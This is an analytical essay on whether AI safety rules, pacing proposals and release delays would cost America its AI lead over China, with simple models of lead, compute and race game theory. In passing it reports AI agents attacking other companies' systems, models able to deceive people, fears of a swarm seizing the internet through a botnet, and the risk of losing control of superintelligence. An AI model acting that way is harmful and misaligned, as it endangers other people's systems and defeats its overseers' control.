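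The most important Chinese rule is a 2023 regulation on generative AI. Developers must register a model with the government and test it before the public can use it. They ask it thousands of questions on sensitive subjects, including "incitement to subvert state power", and the model must give the approved answer to at least 90 per cent of them. They must also screen the training data. At first some companies waited several months for permission, and others gave up on generative AI and turned to industrial uses. Chinese developers therefore need approval before release, though officials are mostly looking for dissent.

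Sheehan thinks capital, researchers and computing power matter far more than policy. He doesn't claim that regulation helped China catch up, only that China's way of regulating kept the damage down. Beijing wrote narrow rules quickly, revised them often, and left the details to technical standards that companies helped shape. Officials who knew little about algorithms in 2022 learned from years of meetings with developers, and enforcement became faster and more sensible. American officials have had less practice, although CAISI has worked directly with OpenAI and Anthropic on testing.

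His example refutes the strong form of the argument, that any serious regulation makes a country fall behind. A country can require months of testing before release and still produce models that compete with the best. But the example doesn't show that testing caused no delay, and China might have caught up sooner without the 2023 rule. Epoch's measure of China's lag peaked at 14 months in May 2024, about ten months after the rule took effect, as one would expect if the rule had slowed Chinese developers. American chip controls, which began in 2022, could also have produced this pattern, so the timing doesn't show that the rule was responsible.

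The rules also differ in kind. Teaching a model to avoid forbidden subjects takes fairly little work at the end of training, and it doesn't stop a company from working on the next model. A rule against building a model until someone has shown it is safe could hold up the research itself. China was also behind, so its developers could wait for a permit and still learn from each new American release, whereas an American company delayed at the frontier has nobody ahead of it to copy. Sheehan's comparison is therefore strongest for the rules America has now, which are milder than China's, and is little help in judging how much stopping a training run would set a company back.

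### Rules that might strengthen America's position

Alexander goes further and argues that safety rules might help America against China. His best example is protecting model weights, since securing a data centre so that a hostile AI can't escape also makes it harder for a Chinese spy to break in. California's law requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights and to do what they describe. Few other laws address the theft of models.

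The enacted text gives less protection than this suggests. Each company sets its own level of security, and the leading ones can't yet keep out well-resourced state hackers. A company must report unauthorised access to a model's weights as a "critical safety incident" only if it leads to death or injury, and New York's law has the same condition. If a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model and hurt nobody, the company might therefore not have to report it under that clause, although this is the theft that matters most to the race. Removing the condition would add almost no burden for developers. From 2028 the Illinois audits should at least show whether companies keep their security promises.

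Disclosure could also help spies if a company had to explain its defences in public. The laws therefore let developers black out trade secrets, security details and anything that would harm national security. They also exempt reports of incidents and internal dangers from public-records requests. Confidential information that only the companies had before will still go to state offices and auditors, which may be easier to hack.

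Tracking chips would probably do more. Alexander notes that safety advocates want chips to report their location, mainly so that governments could verify a future pause, but the same device would expose smuggling. If tracking had stopped half of the smuggled chips in IFP's projection for 2026, America's advantage in new compute would have been nearly 17-fold instead of 11- to 12-fold. By the formula for compute, that would add a little under two months to America's lead if the ratio lasted, about 20 times the lead lost to Alexander's safety rules. Smugglers may learn to disable the trackers, though, and none of the three state laws requires them, so this benefit can't count in favour of the existing rules.

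The June order offers a different advantage by giving defenders time. If the government and power grid operators can use a new model before it goes on sale, they can find and repair flaws that attackers would otherwise use it to find. The order also creates a clearinghouse to coordinate those repairs. But a month is a short time for a rural hospital with old software and no security staff, and a developer in a hurry can choose not to take part in the scheme.

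A rule that prevents an accident may also prevent the harsher law that would have followed. Alexander compares this to aviation after the attacks of 11 September 2001. If there were a 10 per cent chance of an AI disaster that led Congress to halt development for six months, the expected loss would be about 18 days. A safety rule that delayed development by three days would make up for that delay if it cut the chance of disaster by a sixth, and would save six days overall if it halved the chance. These figures are invented, and there is little evidence yet that publishing safety frameworks prevents accidents. California's law, enacted in September 2025, did not stop OpenAI's agents from attacking other companies' systems in the summer of 2026.

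The other half of the argument, that frightening events lead to stricter rules, has better support. That attack was one of Amodei's two reasons for asking the whole industry to slow down. The June order was a response to the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos, which had caused no large-scale harm. Within two months of the model's launch, an administration that had promised to remove AI regulation was designing a scheme to test models before release.

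## Slowing frontier development without China

The state laws probably delay American developers by days. A halt, or any other measure meant to slow the growth of AI capabilities, would delay them longer. Premise D, that restraint would set America back by more than its lead, is therefore more plausible here than it is for disclosure rules. Whether it holds depends on which measure America chooses and on what Chinese developers do in the meantime.

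### Four ways to slow down

A full halt would stop companies from training any model more capable than the ones they have. A compute cap would let them keep training but limit the processing power they could use. Limits on automated research would restrict the use of AI to build better AI, for example by making a company wait before using a new model to help design its successor. A release delay would let companies develop models as fast as they like but require them to delay sales.

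People use "pacing" for all of these. ChinaTalk excludes release delays, because capabilities keep growing while the models stay inside the company. Elon Musk used the term more loosely. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he endorsed Amodei's call to pace the frontier, then said research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public.

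A release delay gives testers time to find out how criminals might misuse a model, but it does little to prevent harm from a model still in development. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. IFP notes that the agents ran on models OpenAI had not released. A longer wait before release would not have stopped them.

### What Amodei proposes

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that calls for a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of that year could not act coherently on their own or deceive people well, so researchers had little to study. Current models can do both. He thinks spending an extra year or two on making AI safe before it reaches critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the danger. He also fears that within six to 12 months a swarm like the one in July could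 take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

His plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, to check whether it keeps its promises. Anthropic committed to this step immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. He says some of this is legally difficult without government help, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Third, democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify it.

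In his second essay, Amodei outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. The most concrete is a waiting period during which a developer could not use a new frontier model to improve future ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that he recommended 60 to 90 days. Anthropic itself adopted a 14-day waiting period, which it may lengthen.

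Amodei's second essay on pacing the frontier answers the argument from China only briefly. According to Zvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei says that America has other ways to hold China back, that fear of China must be weighed against the need for safety, and that America's lead is big enough to allow reasonable precautions. Zvi also lists three bills that Amodei backs: MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. Zvi agrees with all of this and considers the lead safer than Amodei does, partly because he doubts that China would push the frontier much further after catching up.

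Zvi complains that Amodei never says whether he would want a pause that included China. If he would, China is his main reason for rejecting a pause. But he might oppose a pause even with a perfect treaty, because he values the benefits of AI too much or trusts companies to build it safely. In that case, China matters less to his argument than it seems to.

Amodei also thinks democracies can slow down by no more than their lead, but the lead is six or seven months and he wants a year or two.

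### How soon China would draw level

A very simple model shows what his claim assumes. Let L be the American lead in months, s the speed of American progress and c the speed of Chinese progress, where 1 is normal speed. If c is greater than s, China draws level after

L ÷ (c − s) months.

The table uses a lead of seven months. It is an illustration, not a forecast.

| American policy | China keeps its normal speed (c = 1) | China slows to half speed (c = 0.5) |
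|---|---|---|
| Full halt (s = 0) | Level after 7 months | Level after 14 months |
| Half speed (s = 0.5) | Level after 14 months | Never level; the lead stays at 7 months |

Halving China's speed doubles the time a halt can safely last, and it makes it safe for America to move at half speed indefinitely. Amodei's limit is exactly right if c = 1, because every month of progress America gives up then shortens its lead by a month. The limit is too strict if slowing America also slows China.

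There is good reason to think Chinese development would slow too, since Chinese developers gain so much from following American ones. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* makes this argument to people who believe America cannot slow down. The earlier estimate that China's independent research is 13 months behind implies much the same as the right-hand column. If China needs 13 months to pass a halted America from 6.5 months behind, it averages half speed.

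Chinese developers would not slow down immediately after a halt, however, because they would still have several months of American models to learn from. They would slow down only as they ran out. Suppose they kept their normal speed for five months, until they were two months behind, then fell to a quarter of it. Closing the remaining gap would take another eight months, or 13 in all. An observer who checked after five months would see China catching up at full speed and might wrongly conclude that it didn't need American models.

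At half speed, America would still produce new models for China to copy, but more slowly, so c might also settle between 0.5 and 1. If c were 0.75, China would need 28 months to catch up.

The same arithmetic applies to Amodei's year or two. Suppose America has a seven-month lead, delays some dangerous level of capability by 12 months, and still wants to reach it first. China must then arrive at least five months later than it otherwise would. For a 24-month delay, it must arrive at least 17 months later. By ChinaTalk's estimate, ending all fast-following would leave China 13 to 14 months behind, which might allow a one-year delay with only a month or two to spare. A two-year delay would require much tighter chip controls as well, or an agreement with Beijing.

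### Halving compute is different from halving speed

The formula for compute gives 3.25 months of lead per doubling, so a cap that halved the compute American companies use for research would set them back once, by about 3.25 months. A company that lost half its chips would need that long for new chips and better methods to make up the loss. It would then advance at its old speed, not at half speed, and remain a little over three months behind where it would have been.

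On these figures, halving America's research compute would shorten its lead by 3.25 months, whether that lead is seven months or 13. Starting from seven months, a second halving would leave America half a month ahead with a quarter of its original research compute, and a third would put China ahead by almost three months. Working at half speed, by contrast, would use up the whole seven-month lead in 14 months if China kept its pace. ChinaTalk uses the same reasoning to conclude that giving up a large share of compute would lose less ground than people expect.

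This result depends on two assumptions. The first is how many months of progress each doubling of compute is worth. If it is seven, as the top of Scott Alexander's range implies, a single halving wipes out the lead. The second is that American compute keeps growing from its lower base and that having fewer chips for experiments doesn't slow the discovery of better methods. If it does, the loss continues month after month.

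A law that froze American compute at a fixed amount would therefore be much harsher in the long run than one that cut it in half and then let it grow. Suppose China's compute doubled every ten months (an invented figure). Each doubling would shorten America's lead by 3.25 months, so a seven-month lead would disappear in less than two years. The law could avoid this by letting the cap rise each year or by setting it as a multiple of Chinese compute, though officials know only roughly how much compute China has.

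The effect on American power also depends on how companies use the idle chips. IFP wants them to move resources from the riskiest research to serving customers, developing new applications or making AI safer. Hospitals and factories could then get more use out of existing models while the frontier moved more slowly. If national power comes mainly from diffusion, this added use would offset part of what America lost in research.

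### What acceleration changes

The model treats the normal speed of progress as fixed, but METR's findings suggest that it has roughly doubled at Anthropic. Suppose America made its last seven months of progress at double speed. If America then halted, China would need 14 months to catch up at normal speed. But once China caught up, it might accelerate as America had, and each further month of the halt would then put America behind by two months of normal progress. Acceleration therefore gives America more time before China catches up, but makes it much more dangerous to stay halted afterward.

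Limits on automated research target the speedup that comes from using AI to do AI research. If AI has doubled the speed of American research but has not sped up Chinese research, a rule that returned America to ordinary speed would stop the American lead from growing but not shrink it. If AI had doubled Chinese speed too, China would gain a month of ordinary progress on America every month. Before adopting such limits alone, America would need to know how much AI was speeding up Chinese research, which is hard to observe from outside.

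During Amodei's waiting period, a company's researchers keep working with the previous model, so the company loses only the extra help that the new one would have given. If the new model would make research 20 per cent faster, a 14-day wait sets the company back by a little over two days, and a 90-day wait by 15. If it would make research ten times faster, a 90-day wait sets the company back by 81 days. The setback therefore grows as self-improvement gets stronger, and is largest when the danger is greatest. Hawks will object that this is also when waiting alone would harm America most.

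Others think the wait is far too short. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had compared the first essay to driving towards a canyon in thick fog at 50 kilometres an hour instead of 90. After reading the second, he changed the 50 to 85. As an optimistic case, he supposes that six more generations of models would come between the start of runaway self-improvement and disaster. Waiting 14 days for each would add 84 days. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants Congress to require would add 12 to 18 months, roughly the time Amodei asked for in September. The proposed law therefore fits his goal much better than what Anthropic has done voluntarily, but the delay would exceed the present lead over China if China kept going and the new models did nearly all the research.

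### Holding models back from release

In December 2026, ChinaTalk published the most direct attempt to work out how Chinese developers would respond to American pacing. It concludes that restricting what American companies put into research, through limits on compute or on automated research, would lose America a chunk of its lead but probably not all of it. It thinks making companies hold finished models back for longer would probably preserve the true gap and might even widen it. Overall, ChinaTalk thinks slowing down is more compatible with keeping the lead than many people believe, which strengthens the case that America could regulate without waiting for a deal with China.

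ChinaTalk supposes that following America gives China about six months of progress. If American companies waited six months longer to release every model, Chinese companies would lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the balance might hardly change.

A longer release delay could make China appear to be catching up while it actually falls further behind. Suppose, for illustration, that American companies now hold models for two months before release and that Chinese models trail the released American ones by seven months. China is then nine months behind the best model inside an American company. Suppose also that China's own research, with nothing to copy, would trail that internal frontier by 13 months. If American companies held models for six more months, copying alone would leave China 15 months behind, so it would do better to rely on its own research. The true gap would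 grow from nine months to 13. But the released American models would be eight months behind the companies' best, so the public gap would shrink from seven months to five.

mtslive, in *America First*, reaches a similar conclusion, that coordination between American companies might slow the frontier everywhere while preserving their lead, but calls it speculation. It is more than that for the companies that rely on copying most, though several things could weaken the effect. A model that nobody outside can query cannot be distilled, but spies can still steal it and employees can still take its methods to another job. If the autumn's defences already stop most distillation, holding models back takes less away from China, and the gap would stay about the same instead of widening.

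The true gap may also be the wrong one to protect. A model kept inside a company can help its researchers, but American factories and hospitals can't use it. If power comes from diffusion, the public gap matters more, and release delays narrow it. ChinaTalk also expects the companies to lose revenue, but argues that it would not necessarily go to Chinese developers.

### Who a delay really delays

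Withholding a model also affects people who want to defend themselves with it. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, July 2026) presents a mathematical model of this effect. It assumes that a developer already has an AI model useful for both attack and defence, such as one that finds software flaws, and compares keeping it under controlled access with publishing its weights. Under controlled access, sophisticated attackers, including state agencies, try to steal the weights, distil the model, buy access through a middleman or use a foreign model instead. Ordinary defenders, such as the volunteers who maintain widely used software, have fewer of these options.

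If a group finds substitutes at a rate λ, the chance that it has one by time t is 1 − e^(−λt), and its average wait is 1/λ. Commey's baseline rates are 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, which means average waits of about 13 and 17 months. After one year, 61 per cent of the attackers and 50 per cent of the defenders would have a substitute. Publishing the model at the start would have given access to the remaining 39 per cent of attackers and 50 per cent of defenders. Whenever attackers find substitutes faster than defenders, restriction leaves defenders without the capability for longer than attackers, on average.

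This does not mean developers should publish weights. Small-time criminals have almost no way to find a substitute, so publishing gives nearly all of them something new, and nobody can recall weights once they are public. When Commey ran his model with thousands of combinations of assumptions, each of his four policies came out best under some of them. The rates are also assumed rather than measured.

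One of the four policies gives selected defenders the model before everyone else, much like the voluntary 30-day scheme in Trump's June order. The head start helps only if defenders protect their systems before the public release and before attackers find a substitute. If attackers find one at Commey's rate and defenders need three months on average (an invented figure), a 30-day window succeeds 27 per cent of the time, and a 90-day window, the length in the draft that Trump cancelled, succeeds 57 per cent of the time. By this calculation, shortening the window to please people worried about China would have roughly halved the chance that American defenders were ready.

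Commey assumes that the developer's actions don't affect how quickly attackers get a substitute model. That is unrealistic if China relies on querying American models, because restricting a model to its developer removes one of China's routes to a substitute. Suppose distillation and purchased access accounted for half of the attackers' rate of getting a substitute. Keeping the model entirely internal would then raise their average wait from 13 months to 25. But defenders would lose access too, so giving trusted defenders a short period of access, with good protection against copying, looks better than total secrecy.

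### The pauses of 2026 as a test

American companies slowed down several times in 2026. Anthropic held back Mythos from February to June, and Amodei later wrote that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. After the July attack, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. OpenAI announced a broader pause in late September. Anthropic then delayed the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January, and paused the general release of new frontier models.

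Taken at face value, reports from the same months show the American lead growing while American companies paused. In September Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, estimated that the best open models were about 4.4 months behind the best closed ones, measured by the length of task they could complete. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that the open models were also improving faster. By late November Ahmed was writing of a gap of up to nine months.

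The evidence is much weaker than it sounds. Ahmed's nine-month figure is an estimate of what might happen if defences against distillation hold Chinese developers back. Epoch's figure of six to seven months is more solid, but it is hard to compare with Mozilla's because the two use different measures.

Anthropic also strengthened its defences against distillation in October, and the rule on rented computing took effect on 19 November. Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that blocking distillation affects Chinese companies sooner than restricting rented computing, because they use copied data in post-training. Restrictions on rented computing mainly affect the long pre-training runs behind flagship models. So if the lead really grew by November, the stronger defences are a more likely cause than the rule, and both are more likely than the pauses.

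The pauses were also too short or too recent to have measurably reduced the American lead. Interrupting part of OpenAI's training for two weeks would reduce the lead by at most half a month, while estimates of the lead differ by several months. Anthropic had trained the models it released on 9 November before its delay began. Any loss from postponing the next training run should appear in 2027, when the resulting model comes out late.

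A pause at one company is also a poor test because it barely slows American AI development. The American lead depends on the best model from any American company. When Anthropic waits, OpenAI and Google can keep going, and the customers and researchers it loses will mostly go to them. Amodei's "model lead" was probably a lead over American rivals as much as over Chinese ones. A law that applied to every American company would slow the whole frontier, but nothing in 2026 tested such a law.

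The months when Anthropic held back Mythos do fit the prediction, from the calculation above, that the public gap narrows when American companies delay releasing their best models. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July, it was about five months behind the American models on Epoch's index, less than the long-run average of seven. This is only weak support, because better Chinese models would also have narrowed the gap.

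### Can anyone tell whether a company has slowed?

Tech Trenches doubts that the pauses mean much. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts, and Anthropic decides when its own safety work is good enough. The 14-day rule forbids research that improves capabilities but allows safety work, and Anthropic also decides which research counts as which. It kept releasing products that earn money, including Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the first essay. The author still believes Anthropic delayed something, because Anthropic's prospectus mentioned a delay of more than a month and a false statement there would carry legal risk. The prospectus also warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors".

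Amodei's answer is embedded evaluators. The Indian Express quotes him as saying that they can check a company's practices "at the level of nuts and bolts". Zvi welcomed the commitment but reports that it has not fully held up in practice, since even a well-meaning company has secrets to protect and finds full access expensive and annoying. He also thinks a company could easily write risk reports that satisfied a law without revealing much. Karpf concludes from Amodei's warnings that the industry should not regulate itself and that society should stop entrusting people like him with so much power.

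These objections support a legal limit more than they count against slowing down. A company that slows down voluntarily and in secret can speed up again whenever a rival gets ahead. Outsiders can't check whether it slowed down or, if it says the rival is Chinese, whether that is true. A legal limit with independent inspectors would at least bind American competitors equally.

The delay may also have protected the lead by improving security. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic moved staff to security work and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. No one yet knows whether this has prevented a theft of a frontier model's weights, but preventing even one would justify the six-week delay.

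### Preparing before deciding

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to support developing tools to deliberately pace automated AI research. IFP found the evidence for their case mixed. AI is clearly taking over more research tasks, and company leaders expect full automation by 2028. But Epoch's measurements up to August showed no recent speed-up in capabilities, although Anthropic's own measurements did show one.

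IFP therefore proposes limiting the pace of AI development only if companies cross set thresholds. The government would decide in advance which kinds of automated research pose severe risks, and at what level. A company that crossed a threshold would have reasons to move chips and staff from that research to wider use of existing AI or work on safety. AI might still improve much faster than it does today. People who think runaway self-improvement is impossible could accept the rule too, since they would expect it never to be triggered.

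To make this possible, IFP recommends 23 preparatory steps, including an annual budget of at least $84 million for CAISI, whistleblower protection, and a trial data centre built so that outsiders can verify what its chips are doing. Several would directly lengthen the American lead by closing gaps in chip controls, countering distillation, guarding model weights, and building more power plants. IFP also wants to avoid any policy that systematically disadvantages careful companies and countries.

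Almost none of this would slow American developers, so someone who accepts every premise of the argument from China could still support it. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a shortened version of the proposals, acknowledges that IFP's researchers are not certain the benefits of pacing outweigh the downsides, especially if the government regulates badly. They want to prepare anyway, because a frightened Congress without good options might choose a bad one, such as a ban on new data centres. Like the frozen compute cap in the earlier example, that ban would shrink the lead further every year. It would also leave less computing power for hospitals, factories and safety research.

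Thresholds are difficult to rely on because, if research speeds up sharply, a government might have only a few weeks to act after a company crosses one. Public reports can also understate how fast a company is moving, as Anthropic's did. A government that learned of the crossing late would face the choice it had hoped to avoid, between halting development abruptly while Chinese developers kept working and imposing no restraint.

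## Models of a technology race

How fast China pushes AI development depends partly on what its leaders expect America to do, and American choices depend on China in the same way. Game theory is the mathematics of situations in which each side's best move depends on the other's. It shows which beliefs about danger and reward would make racing sensible, but it can't predict what either government will do.

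### When racing pays

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose, without knowing the other's choice, whether to develop AGI at a normal pace or speed up by neglecting safety. One country develops AGI first and receives A, while the other receives B for using the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one speeds up, the other's chance falls to x. If either speeds up, both countries bear an expected loss of c from the risk of catastrophe.

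Suppose, with invented figures, that A is 100, B is 20 and x is 25 per cent. If both countries hold back, each can expect 60 points. A country that speeds up alone raises its chance of winning from 50 to 75 per cent, which is worth 0.25 × (100 − 20) = 20 points, but it also bears the cost c. The tables list America's payoff first.

If c is 10, the game is a prisoner's dilemma:

| | China restrains | China races |
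|---|---|---|
| America restrains | 60, 60 | 30, 70 |
| America races | 70, 30 | 50, 50 |

America does better by racing whatever China does, and so does China. Both therefore race and get 50, although both could have had 60.

If c is 30, it becomes an assurance game:

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| America restrains | 60, 60 | 10, 50 |
| America races | 50, 10 | 30, 30 |

Now neither country gains by racing against a rival that restrains itself. But if China races, America still does better by racing too, so each needs some assurance that the other will restrain itself. In general, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma when (0.5 − x) × (A − B) is greater than c.

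If each country would lose 200 points in a catastrophe, these tables correspond to risks of 5 and 15 per cent, and the game stops being a prisoner's dilemma at 10 per cent. Each country counts only its own losses. If half of the harm fell on third countries, each rival would expect to lose only 15 points at a 15 per cent risk, and the game would again be a prisoner's dilemma.

Both governments also have to see the danger. If America puts c at 30 but China puts it at 10, China will race regardless, and America's best reply is to race too. Abraham and colleagues assume that both governments judge the risk alike and that a second racer adds no danger, so in their model America loses no safety by joining a race that China has begun. If a second racer added more than 20 points of expected harm, America would do better to hold back even if China raced.

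In this model somebody always builds AGI, so restraint resembles pacing. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, instead compares building superintelligence with a ban under which nobody builds it. If a catastrophe is r times as bad as winning is good, building it alone is worse than the ban once the chance of catastrophe exceeds 1 ÷ (1 + r). That threshold is 50 per cent if r is 1, 10 per cent if r is 9, and 1 per cent if r is 99. The author considers 9 a conservative value for r, since catastrophe probably means extinction. One reader objected that a leader who hoped superintelligence would keep him alive indefinitely might value winning far more.

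That formula doesn't include how bad it would be to lose to China, but this does affect how much trust a ban requires. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent and r is 9. If losing is as bad as winning is good, America should hold back when it is at least 44 per cent confident that China will too. If losing is five times as bad, America needs to be at least 71 per cent confident. So people who dread Chinese dominance have good reason to demand better inspections, but their dread alone doesn't make a ban irrational.

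Countries can also revise their choices over time. In a second version of the model by Abraham and colleagues, AGI may arrive in any round, and both countries earn something from ordinary AI until it does. In the prisoner's dilemma above, racing alone gains 10 points. If each country sticks to one strategy and AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving each round, restraint can hold as long as it earns 1.1 points a round more from ordinary AI than racing alone would. At a 50 per cent chance, it has to earn 10 points a round more. Restraint is therefore easier to sustain while AGI is distant. But faster development may well earn more from ordinary AI, which would make restraint harder.

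If countries can detect cheating and respond to it, the threat of a permanent race gives each another reason not to cheat. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) adds accumulating risks, such as misuse and proliferation, and finds that they could also create conditions for cooperation.

### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) assumes that teams are racing to build AI and models how much safety each will give up to win. Each team has a capability drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

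For example, a team with a capability of 0.8 and a safety level of 0.5 scores 0.3. It loses to a team with a capability of 0.6 and a safety level of 0.2, which scores 0.4 and then has an 80 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

Hostility ranges from 0, where teams don't mind who succeeds, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The teams settle on safety levels that none of them would change alone. The table applies the paper's formulas to a few cases. When the maximum capability is higher, skill matters more and skipping precautions matters less.

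| Teams | Hostility | Maximum capability | Disaster risk if no team knows any capability | If each knows only its own | If all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Less hostility between teams always reduces the danger, and extra teams usually increase it. Extra teams reduce the danger when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

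The race is safest when no team knows even its own strength, because a team that discovers it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to drop precautions. Whether it is better for teams to know one another's capabilities or only their own depends on how hostile they are and how much skill matters.

The model is more useful for seeing which changes raise or lower risk than for these percentages, which aren't forecasts. It lets teams abandon safety completely and assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. Real developers can do harm long before anyone wins, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

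### Close races and clear leaders

When everyone knows everyone's capabilities, Armstrong and colleagues' result is simple. The most capable team wins, and

winner's safety = lead ÷ hostility,

up to a maximum of 1. With hostility at 1, a lead of 0.1 allows a safety level of only 0.1, while a lead of 0.5 allows 0.5. A close follower could win by cutting a few precautions, so the leader has to cut its own to stay in front.

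This supports Amodei's wish for a large lead. It also gives opponents of restraint a reasonable argument, because a rule that used up the lead without making AI safer could make the rest of the race more reckless. But in the model, a lead reduces danger only if the leader uses it to take precautions.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) models a race in which states can trade safety for performance as they develop a military technology whose failure could harm everyone. Races are usually more dangerous when a small advantage in performance greatly improves the chance of victory. Anyone who believes that a few months' lead in AI would bring dominance should therefore expect more recklessness from both sides.

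States that learn they are far apart in capability compete less, but those that learn they are close cut safety drastically. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that a race is usually less dangerous when states know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own. A published estimate that America was two years ahead might ease the competition, while an estimate that the countries were level might intensify it.

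A clear lead is less reassuring if the follower is willing to take risks while behind. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models when states deploy a technology before they have learned to limit its dangers, such as accidental escalation in a crisis. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the follower isn't very capable, the follower won't use the risky technology unless it catches up, so the dangerous moment is when it draws level. But a capable follower in a bitter rivalry can choose to use the technology while still behind, and this case may describe America and China better.

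A leader might also bargain for the follower's restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a deal in which the follower agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards of being first are high, this works only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large, presumably because a close follower would rather try to win and a distant one has little to offer the leader.

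### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman turn the case for racing against itself. They accept its assumptions for the sake of argument and reason, in *The Manhattan Trap*, roughly as follows:

1. Superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage.
2. States understand this and put their own survival first.
3. A state that saw a rival close to success would therefore have reason to attack its project or steal from it.
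4. The winner might lose control of a system powerful enough to defeat any army.
5. If it kept control, whoever ran the system would have the same advantage over the country's own institutions.
6. Each state is therefore safer if nobody builds superintelligence, and will hold back if it trusts the other to do the same.

The military assumption is hard to satisfy. Capabilities would have to advance suddenly, because gradual progress would give rivals time to catch up or intervene. The new system would also have to overcome nuclear deterrence.

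Katzke and Futerman describe three ways a racing state could escape attack, and they see a problem with each. If its rival didn't understand what was at stake, the rival wouldn't be racing to superintelligence, and there would be no reason to race against it. If the state tried to keep its project secret, the project's size would make that hard. If the rival held off because it expected to win, the race would be too close to leave time for safety. Tighter security against spies doesn't solve the problem, since a rival that can't steal the technology has more reason to attack.

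Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, but they argue that the first assumption makes it both worse and more likely. A machine that could defeat every army could also defeat its makers, and the sudden leap needed to build it would leave little time to develop new methods of control.

The domestic danger is a weaker reason for governments to hold back. Citizens would lose from an extreme concentration of power, but a president or party leadership that expected to hold the power might welcome it. The argument leaves out this difference because it models each state as a single actor that wants to survive.

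Katzke and Futerman illustrate the conclusion with an assurance game. Each state gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will. With the payoffs in the second table above, it would need to be at least two-thirds sure. The trust required therefore depends heavily on payoffs that nobody has measured, though Katzke and Futerman are right that inspection need not be perfect.

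The paper also gives an example in which America chooses to race. America thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and that there is a 20 per cent chance China will build it if America doesn't. If America considers a Chinese success as bad as losing control, it will build. An agreement could change that decision by lowering the chance that China builds it to below 10 per cent.

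Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could detect a superintelligence project because it would need the largest data centres and would look different from civilian AI. They concede that detection would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed far fewer chips. It may already be hard, because training and ordinary use look alike from outside.

The assumption that governments understand the stakes is doubtful too. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete evidence of it. Officials who dismissed it wouldn't race for it deliberately, but they might let companies build it for profit.

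Even if every step holds, the argument applies only to people who expect AI to bring permanent control. Katzke and Futerman distinguish a race to superintelligence from the ordinary aim of keeping a general technological advantage. Someone who worries about China leading in manufacturing can accept their conclusion and still want America to develop AI quickly.

### The footrace

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, a commentary on the website of the Institute for Law and AI, argue that a closer race strengthens the case for cooperation. Many Americans had concluded after DeepSeek released R1 that a closer race meant they should run faster. Goldstein and Salib imagine a ten-mile footrace whose winner gets $50 million and whose loser is shot. A runner who starts nine and a half miles ahead may reasonably run, but two runners who start level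 should cancel the race if they can agree to do so.

If dying is ten times as bad as the prize is good, running is worthwhile only if the chance of winning is more than 91 per cent. At even odds, it makes sense to cancel the race whenever dying is worse than the prize is good.

Goldstein and Salib answer the objection that AI, unlike a footrace, has no finish line and the size of the lead matters. They grant that each extra step might be worth more than the last. A country whose AI is 5 per cent better might gain 5 per cent more of the world's output, while one whose AI is 10 per cent better might gain 20 per cent more. But then the early steps are worth the least, so two evenly matched countries would each spend heavily for small gains, which the other could cancel by spending as much.

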